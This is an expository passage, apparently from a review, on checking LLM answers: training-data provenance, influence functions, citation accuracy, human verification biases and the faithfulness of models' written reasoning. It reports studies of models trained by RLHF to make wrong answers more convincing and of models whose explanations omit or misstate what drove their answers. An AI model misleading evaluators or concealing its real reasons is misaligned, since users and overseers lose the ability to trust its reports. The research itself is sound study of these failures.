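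The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can reproduce a source in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match. The tool did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

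### Estimating the influence of training examples

Text matching finds documents that resemble an answer, whereas influence functions are an attempt to find the documents that caused it. They estimate how the model's parameters, and therefore its output, would change if a given passage were added to the training data.

The direct way to find out would be to train the model again with and without the passage. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million, so nobody will do this for every document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead estimated the effect from the finished model. In its standard form, the calculation is

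influence ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

The calculation starts with a chosen answer, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The term ∇*f* lists how much *f* would change if each parameter rose slightly. The term ∇*L* lists the same for *L*, which measures how badly the model predicts a training passage. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces *L*. The rest of the training data holds some parameters in place more firmly than others, and the Hessian, *H*, measures how firmly. The last step is to multiply the three terms in the formula, repeat the calculation for other passages and rank the results.

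Suppose a model has a single parameter, that raising it by one unit would raise *f* by 2 and reduce the passage's *L* by 0.5, and that *H* is 10. The influence is −2 × (1/10) × (−0.5) = 0.1, so giving the passage slightly more weight in training would make the answer more likely. If the rest of the data constrained the parameter ten times as strongly, *H* would be 100 and the influence only 0.01.

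The third step is very hard for a real model because *H* has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, *H* has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation that avoids computing them all. They also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the answer, so a document could state exactly the fact in question and still score near zero.

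Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it did poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating *H* and the formula's assumption that the model has fully settled when training stops, which may not be true. Their most basic objection was that a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. If they are right, more computing power won't solve the problem.

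A high influence score is an estimate that giving a passage more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. It doesn't show that the passage is true or that the answer depended on it. Other documents may contain the same fact, so the model might have given the same answer without this one.

It is also hard to test whether the scores are right. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a related method, describes a benchmark that gives credit for retrieving training passages that state the same fact as the model's answer. But the model may have learned the fact from a different passage. Influence functions also require too much computation to be practical for trillions of tokens, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose to match text instead.

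### Giving the checker a page to open

Many chatbots now offer citations, which don't require access to the training data. Before the model answers, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to those sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

A link gives the checker evidence from outside the model, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim. The model may have written the claim from what it learned in training and then cited a page that seemed to support it.

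Two measures describe how useful the citations are. Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a citation. Citation support is the share of cited claims that the cited page actually backs. An answer can do well on one and badly on the other, as these three invented answers of ten claims each show:

| Answer | Claims with a citation | Cited claims that the page backs | Coverage | Support |
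|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 80% | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

Answer B has perfect support, but nine of its ten claims have no citation to check. A developer who reported only support would make B look like the best of the three, although A's citations back six times as many claims.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it suits the reader's purpose. For example, a trial in healthy adults may fully support the statement that a dose is safe, but a nurse treating patients with weak kidneys needs evidence about them.

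### How often citations hold up

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and checks whether a model's sources support the statements in its answers. Its judgements agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. In early 2024, models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent links, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it provided.

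*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger version of the study, with seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, and some sources contradicted the response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses weren't fully supported.

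The unsupported statements seem to cluster within responses. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but just over half of GPT-4o's responses were. Unless GPT-4o's responses were very short, a checker who finds one unsupported statement has good reason to look harder at the rest of that response.

A statement can be true even if none of the cited pages supports it, so these figures don't mean that 30% of the statements were false. SourceCheckup's ratings also differ from the doctors' often enough that small gaps between models mean little. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its results may not represent current models. Web search largely ensured that the links worked, but the study shows that a working link is a poor sign that the page supports the answer.

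Chatbots also cite sources inconsistently. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than their answers referred to. ChatGPT sometimes put links in the text, sometimes gave only a list and sometimes cited nothing. When there is only a list, the reader has to work out which page is meant to support which claim, and ten claims and eight pages make 80 possible pairs.

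Developers can reduce the work of checking an answer by linking each claim to a particular passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits a medical answer into individual facts and traces each one to a source document. The person checking the answer no longer has to search for the right passage but still has to read it and decide whether it supports the fact.

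Even short answers can take a long time to check. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports a trial in which researchers asked four models background questions from medical reviews. Three provided no citations even when asked for them. All four answered within seconds, but the researchers spent 10 minutes to an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking the answers.

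## How people judge answers and which errors they miss

Citations and search engines help only if the person checking an answer uses them well. The checker has to decide whether to look anything up, which sources to read, how much weight to give them and when to stop. Researchers study these steps by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which answers they accept.

Suppose a café owner asks a model whether a supplier can cancel their contract without notice, and the model incorrectly answers yes. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct, may lead the owner to accept the answer without checking it. An owner who does check may be affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, because they may already believe the model's answer.

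### Deciding whether to check

*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Three of the six chatbot answers were right, and which three varied from person to person. Participants could ask the chatbot more, click through to a web search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

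Most participants either always checked or never did. Not counting visits to other AI tools, 82 opened web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one, although the researchers measured trust after the task, which may have influenced the ratings. Whether people check therefore seems to depend mainly on their habits.

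Attitudes also affected which answers people accepted. Participants who trusted chatbots more accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot rejected more of both. In signal detection terms, these attitudes changed people's response bias more than their sensitivity. Participants who reported knowing more about AI were better at judging wrong answers and not significantly worse at judging right ones, which looks more like higher sensitivity.

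Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but several web sources wrongly call a more famous 2006 study of Asian elephants the first. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the researchers didn't record those tools' answers, and these people may differ from the rest in other ways. Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, so the 199 who stayed may not be typical.

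### Choosing what to look at

The café owner could read the whole contract, read only the clauses that a search picks out, or ask another AI to explain the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared these three kinds of help. They had a model extract five details, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three popular articles about threatened animals. The model also wrote plausible wrong versions, and the researchers set the share of wrong answers shown at about 30%. Each of 162 members of the public judged 15 answers with one aid: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or a language model's explanation.

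| Aid | Seconds per judgement | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the averages that Irons and colleagues report. Participants judged an answer rightly if they accepted a correct one or rejected a wrong one. If 30% of answers are wrong and people accept a share *m* of those, then

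accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.3 × (1 − 2*m*)

With the AI explanation, accuracy was 80.8% and participants accepted 86.5% of all answers. Accuracy minus the acceptance rate is −5.7 percentage points, which makes *m* about 0.6.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, yet people with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. They were only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity, as usually measured in signal detection, was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. The explanation mostly made people more willing to accept answers, which reduces overall accuracy only a little when 70% of the answers are correct. If half the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been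 82% with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation.

One likely reason is that the paragraphs only gave people evidence, while the explanation also included a recommended decision. For simple answers, such as a location, the aid made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did better with the full article than with the explanation.

The test conditions were unfavorable to explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one instead. A model with neutral instructions might have misled people less. The researchers also told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The participants had no stake in the data, unlike a researcher who needs it for a study.

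### Weighing what turns up

The participants in that study were given the evidence, but the café owner would have to find it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find evidence when they have time and web access. The researchers hired 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into or from Lojban, an artificial language. Specialists wrote or adapted them so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the question itself. Each question had two possible answers, and the first was correct exactly half the time.

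For each question, participants went through four steps:

1. They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read a long answer from GPT-4, in the version that OpenAI released in June 2023. The researchers had told them that these answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half the participants also received six questions to research, which the same model had written to help them evaluate its answer.
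3. They moved the slider again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants who received only its answer got 74% right, and those who also received the research questions got 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer without checking it. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question. Participants rejected about one right answer for every wrong answer they corrected.

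Participants started close to even odds, so the model's answers helped them a great deal. But their confidence in those answers rose when they read them and again after the research, even when the answers were wrong. The research increased the odds they put on the model's answer by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. It therefore gave them some information, but too little to lift their accuracy above the model's.

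Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. But most of the sentences in a wrong answer can be true. The model might tell the café owner that many supply contracts contain a termination clause, that such clauses often set a notice period and that a serious breach can end a contract early. The owner can confirm all three and still not have checked whether this supplier can cancel without notice.

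GPT-4's suggested research questions often led people to look for the wrong things. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions would probably lead a non-specialist towards the correct answer. Even among those it marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. In the first wave of 67 participants, people given the suggestions did significantly worse than people without them, but the 39 participants in the second wave showed no such difference.

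These results come from an old model, lay participants and questions with only two options. The researchers say the bias may be weaker when experts check the answers. But current models also make mistakes on questions their users can't answer, and the better a model is, the harder it is for people to do better than they would by accepting every answer. Recchia and colleagues think a similar strategy, in which people answer what they know and otherwise defer to the model, may explain part of an earlier result that seemed to show people overseeing a model successfully.

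### Deciding when to stop

Some participants stopped checking because they had found nothing against the model's answer. One concluded that a wrong answer was correct because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another said they did not understand the legal question well enough to decide, and went with the AI because it was usually right.

How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to expose an error. Suppose the café owner believes that the model is right 75% of the time, and that a 20-minute search would expose one wrong answer in five and would never cast doubt on a right one. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

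0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%

To justify 95% confidence, the search would have to be good enough to expose about 84% of wrong answers.

So a search can reasonably make someone slightly more confident in a particular wrong answer, but if they weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average. In the example, the owner's confidence would rise from 75% to 79% for four wrong answers in five and drop to zero for the fifth, for an average of 63%. By contrast, the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. There were only 12 such answers, so the choice of questions may explain some of the rise, for example if the web pages people found were misleading in the same way as the model. The participants' own accounts suggest that they also gave too much weight to finding no contradiction.

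People also stop checking when two sources agree. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* most often said they chose an answer because sources agreed, and the researchers think that many settled for a single page that agreed with the chatbot. That page may be a source of the chatbot's error. Searching can mislead people even without a chatbot. In five experiments cited in *The Decision to Verify*, Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online about false or misleading news articles were 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

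Other people respond to doubt by asking the model again. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, put false information into a chatbot's replies and had 77 people use it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and compared these with how much of the false information ended up in people's work. People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to skip reading the task first, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Sometimes they hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but accepted the false information anyway. A second reply from the same model is not independent evidence, so they never checked their doubts independently. People who relied on it less read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.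 These are correlations, so they don't show that making people read the task first would help them catch errors.

### Fluency, length and stated confidence

The way an answer is written also affects whether people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long, detailed explanation from a person usually shows that they have worked on the question, but a model can produce one just as easily for a guess.

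Assessing an answer on several separate criteria may not solve this. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models in three rounds, using separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The evaluators often confused these criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and found well-written wrong answers credible. This is partly an interpretation of the evaluators' comments, so it supports the idea that people rely on style when they are overloaded but doesn't measure how often they do.

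A friendly tone can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

However, warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy or change how often people checked. Agreement can change without accuracy changing because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer might still choose another wrong one. The effect on agreement was only just statistically significant and was one of many the researchers tested, so it needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, most people probably didn't notice it, since only seven participants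 mentioned the tone when they explained their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

### Training models on people's approval

If people tend to approve of convincing answers, training a model on their approval could make its wrong answers more convincing. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

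Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models now long out of date. One answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Instead of using human ratings for the programs, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people evaluating programs tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own.

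The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run the code. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their output more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and from 47% to 70% in another, where the predicted ratings came from people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they did not put in less effort.

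Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the wrong answers. Before training, the story model sometimes switched from arguing for one option to arguing for the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some written after training passed all of the student's tests.

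Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted people's ratings was not given the story. The training therefore had almost no way to reward correct answers, but it could still reward arguments that sounded good. It also cut short about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

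Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story experiment with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward merely by becoming more persuasive. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore probably doesn't fully explain the original result, which may also depend on the model.

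Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, so the evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models is unaffected. But it no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Wen told them that the information was deliberately limited because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

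### When people do catch errors

People can often do better than accepting every answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave participants GPT-4o mini's answers to medical questions, half of which were wrong, along with links and a search tool. People who saw only the answers accepted 83% of the correct ones and 52% of the wrong ones. They judged about 66% correctly, compared with 50% if they had accepted everything.

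Checking improves on accepting everything only if people correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. For questions with two possible answers, and a model that is right a share *p* of the time, that means

share of errors caught ÷ share of correct answers rejected > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In the medical study, people caught 48% of the errors and rejected 17% of the correct answers, a ratio of about 2.8. If the model had been right 75% of the time, they would have needed a ratio above 3 to improve on its accuracy, and they would have scored about 74%, slightly less than the model. Recchia and colleagues' participants had almost exactly this result. People with the full article in Irons and colleagues' study had a ratio of about 8, so their checking would still improve on a model that was right 85% of the time, but not 90%. These calculations assume that people's error rates stay the same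 as models improve, though people who learn that a model is usually right may accept even more of its answers. They also treat all mistakes as equally serious, although missing an error in a drug dose may harm a patient, while a false alarm may waste ten minutes.

Answers are easier to check when the evidence is close at hand and easy to compare with them. Expertise should help too, because an expert needs less of that evidence. But experts also miss errors, as Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *EduPanel* when they planted some. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos on their own, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

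The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had planted errors. Discarding alterations that nobody could check fairly from the video left 26 planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these, counting a clear disagreement as a catch, and also disagreed with 10% of the AI's scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They caught 51% of the undeserved praise and 40% of the undeserved criticism.

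The experts seldom changed their own scores. They changed 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. For a planted error, keeping the original score was often the right response.

Rating a teaching video is a matter of judgement, so these figures may not apply to factual answers. The experts agreed only moderately in their own scores, and a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Some of the planted errors may therefore have looked like reasonable differences of opinion. But the detection rate changed little when Dong and colleagues replaced the reference scores with averages of the experts' scores.

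Raters also need expertise in the subject they are judging. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Feeling familiar with a subject is not enough. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who said they were more familiar with a topic accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers about it.

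Forming an answer before seeing the model's can also help, because it gives the checker something to compare. Dong and colleagues' raters had their own scores to refer to, and were better at catching the AI's larger errors. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an estimate first, but their estimates were close to chance, so disagreeing with the model gave them almost no information. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's output first, so neither measured how much the order matters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues warn that asking for an answer in advance, like other measures designed to make people think harder, takes effort and may lead people to reject good advice.

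A model can also show how uncertain it is, which could help people decide what to check. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues had less success. They divided 192 people with degrees, none of whom worked in medicine, into four groups. One group saw no uncertainty signals. Each of the others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words about which the model was least certain. All four groups judged between 62% and 66% of the answers correctly, with no significant difference between them. The shading raised the share of answers on which people agreed with the model from 67% to 73%, but it did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

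Scores for each step cut the share of questions for which people searched the web from 34% to 25%. People who saw the scores searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, while the group without signals showed no clear difference. But this did not make them more accurate. The questions were hard enough that a search did not always settle them, and the scores were not very reliable. The scores came from the model itself, and the researchers deliberately did not select the reliable ones, because models are often overconfident when they are wrong. A high score on a wrong answer gives people a reason to skip a search that might have exposed the error.

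## Explanations that models give of their own answers

Anyone can check that 36 + 59 is 95, but the answer doesn't show how a model reached it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how it had added these numbers, it described the usual school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Measurements of its internal activity suggested that it had instead combined calculation with a memorised pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of many cases in which a model's account of its reasoning leaves out something important.

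A reader can check a model's answer to a sum because the correct answer doesn't depend on the model. The model's explanation of how it reached that answer describes a process inside the model, and nobody has a correct account of that process to compare it with. Independent evidence about the process has to come from experiments on the model or measurements of its activity, and someone who has only the text can't do either.

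Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into criteria that researchers can examine separately. Suppose a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm, writing that the long side is 13 cm and the total is 30 cm. Each step should be relevant, so that changing it would change the answer. The answer should also depend on the steps. If the question contained a false hint that the total is 32 cm and the model copied it, the steps would not be the reason for the answer. A complete explanation would mention the hint. Barez and colleagues also prefer sound reasoning but don't strictly require it, since a model can reason badly.

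### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

A model can give its reasons before or after its answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it writes out steps first, and these become part of the input for the answer, so they can change it. An explanation written after the answer can't affect it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both in one experiment. They gave three open-weight models 50 requests, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", and ran each 100 times. One expected item, here Einstein, appeared in over 99% of the lists. They then inserted a reason to leave Einstein out at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The reason was either plausible, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, or extreme, that the model hated humans. Finally, they asked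 the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

| Model | Lists that still included the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Explanations that gave the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The reasoning clearly affected the lists, but the later explanations usually gave another reason, such as a focus on diversity of fields. Some disclosure figures may be too low. Hao and colleagues write that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 replies, one for every altered run. If these include lists that still had the item, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the plausible reason for up to 63% of the lists that left the item out. The same correction raises its figure for the extreme reason only from 5% to 7%. Models may also treat reasons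 inserted by researchers differently from reasons they produce themselves.

Reasoning that comes before an answer doesn't always affect it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that small models had solved in written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On school maths problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B ignored the altered step 94.5% of the time and followed it to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. On harder reasoning problems, it followed the error 40.9% of the time. They altered numbers in the maths problems and statements in the others, but difficulty mattered more than the type of change. On a harder arithmetic task, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

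Jia and Mu used another model to sort the results, and whether it classed an error as ignored or corrected depended heavily on its instructions. The finding about wrong answers is firmer, because two people who sorted 500 results by hand agreed every time on whether the tested model had followed the error. A small model with extra training in reasoning followed fewer errors overall, so the figures for Gemma may not apply to current reasoning models.

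If the pattern holds more widely, the written steps reveal little about how a model solves easy problems, whose answers a checker can often verify directly. They influence the model's answers more on hard problems, where the checker needs the steps more. Even then, an answer may also depend on something the steps leave out.

### Tests that plant a hint

Researchers can find such omissions by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always (A), and then asked a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked (A) and wrote detailed justifications for it even when it was wrong, without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as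 36% on a set of tasks.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested versions of GPT-3.5 with nine kinds of bias. They read 1,040 responses that had followed a bias. For most kinds, no response mentioned the bias, and the highest share that mentioned it for any kind was 14%.

The biased reasoning was often hard to fault. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 wrote that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different answer, it wrote that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 27% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer, so checking for gaps in the logic would not have exposed the bias.

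In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA, such as an answer suggested by the user, or one placed in data attached to the question or in what looked like leaked grading code. They asked each question with and without the hint and, when the hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length did not indicate a full account.

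Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the models' answers to questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 40% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its number of parameters did.

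A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, a checker who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

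Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An explanation may therefore be least complete when the answer is right, and a checker who sees a right answer has little reason to look further.

These percentages depend on who or what decides whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that came from the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, as does a comparison between studies that used different methods.

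Counting acknowledgements also rewards a model that mentions every possible influence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. The associated measure is the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose the bank from the first section changes the postcode on 100 loan applications, and 20 decisions change. The model's explanations mention the postcode in 15 of those 20 cases and in 10 of the other 80. The correlation is

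(15 × 70 − 5 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) ≈ 0.58

where 70 is the number of unchanged decisions whose explanations correctly leave the postcode out. A model that mentioned the postcode in half of each group would catch some real influences, but the correlation would be 0, because a mention would tell the bank nothing.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

If an explanation leaves out a hint, the rest of it can still be true. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs many calculations in parallel, so a written account has to omit most of them.

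The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those explanations. In one, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smaller of two Llama models, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

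Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take this as evidence that a single explanation often leaves things out because it lacks room for everything. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would also get close to 90% over 16 independent attempts, and a checker normally reads only one explanation. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was black squares or attached data.

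The dispute has limited practical importance for a checker. If the bank's model refuses an applicant partly because of the postcode and its explanation mentions only debt, the bank doesn't learn that the postcode affected the decision, whether the explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete. However, Zaman and Srivastava's results show that the written reasoning can still influence the answer when it omits the hint, so researchers shouldn't dismiss it as something the model makes up after reaching the answer.

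Many researchers have mistakenly treated a model's written reasoning as an accurate account of what the model did. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety claim depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Fluency may be part of the reason. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022) compared people's and GPT-3's explanations of answers to commonsense questions. GPT-3's explanations were as grammatical as people's on both easy and hard questions, but on hard questions they supported the answer significantly less well than people's did. A reader who judged by the writing would not have noticed this weakness. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answers, so the study measured the quality of its explanations, not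 their faithfulness.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Hint tests work only if models follow the hints, so they become less informative as developers fix this weakness. In the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", because recent models rarely showed the behaviour that the older tests relied on. Claude models still follow some hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

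*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need a hint. If an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model decides that a 45-year-old patient has no heart disease and cites the patient's age and normal blood pressure as reasons. A reader could use this explanation to predict the model's answer for a 65-year-old patient who is otherwise the same.

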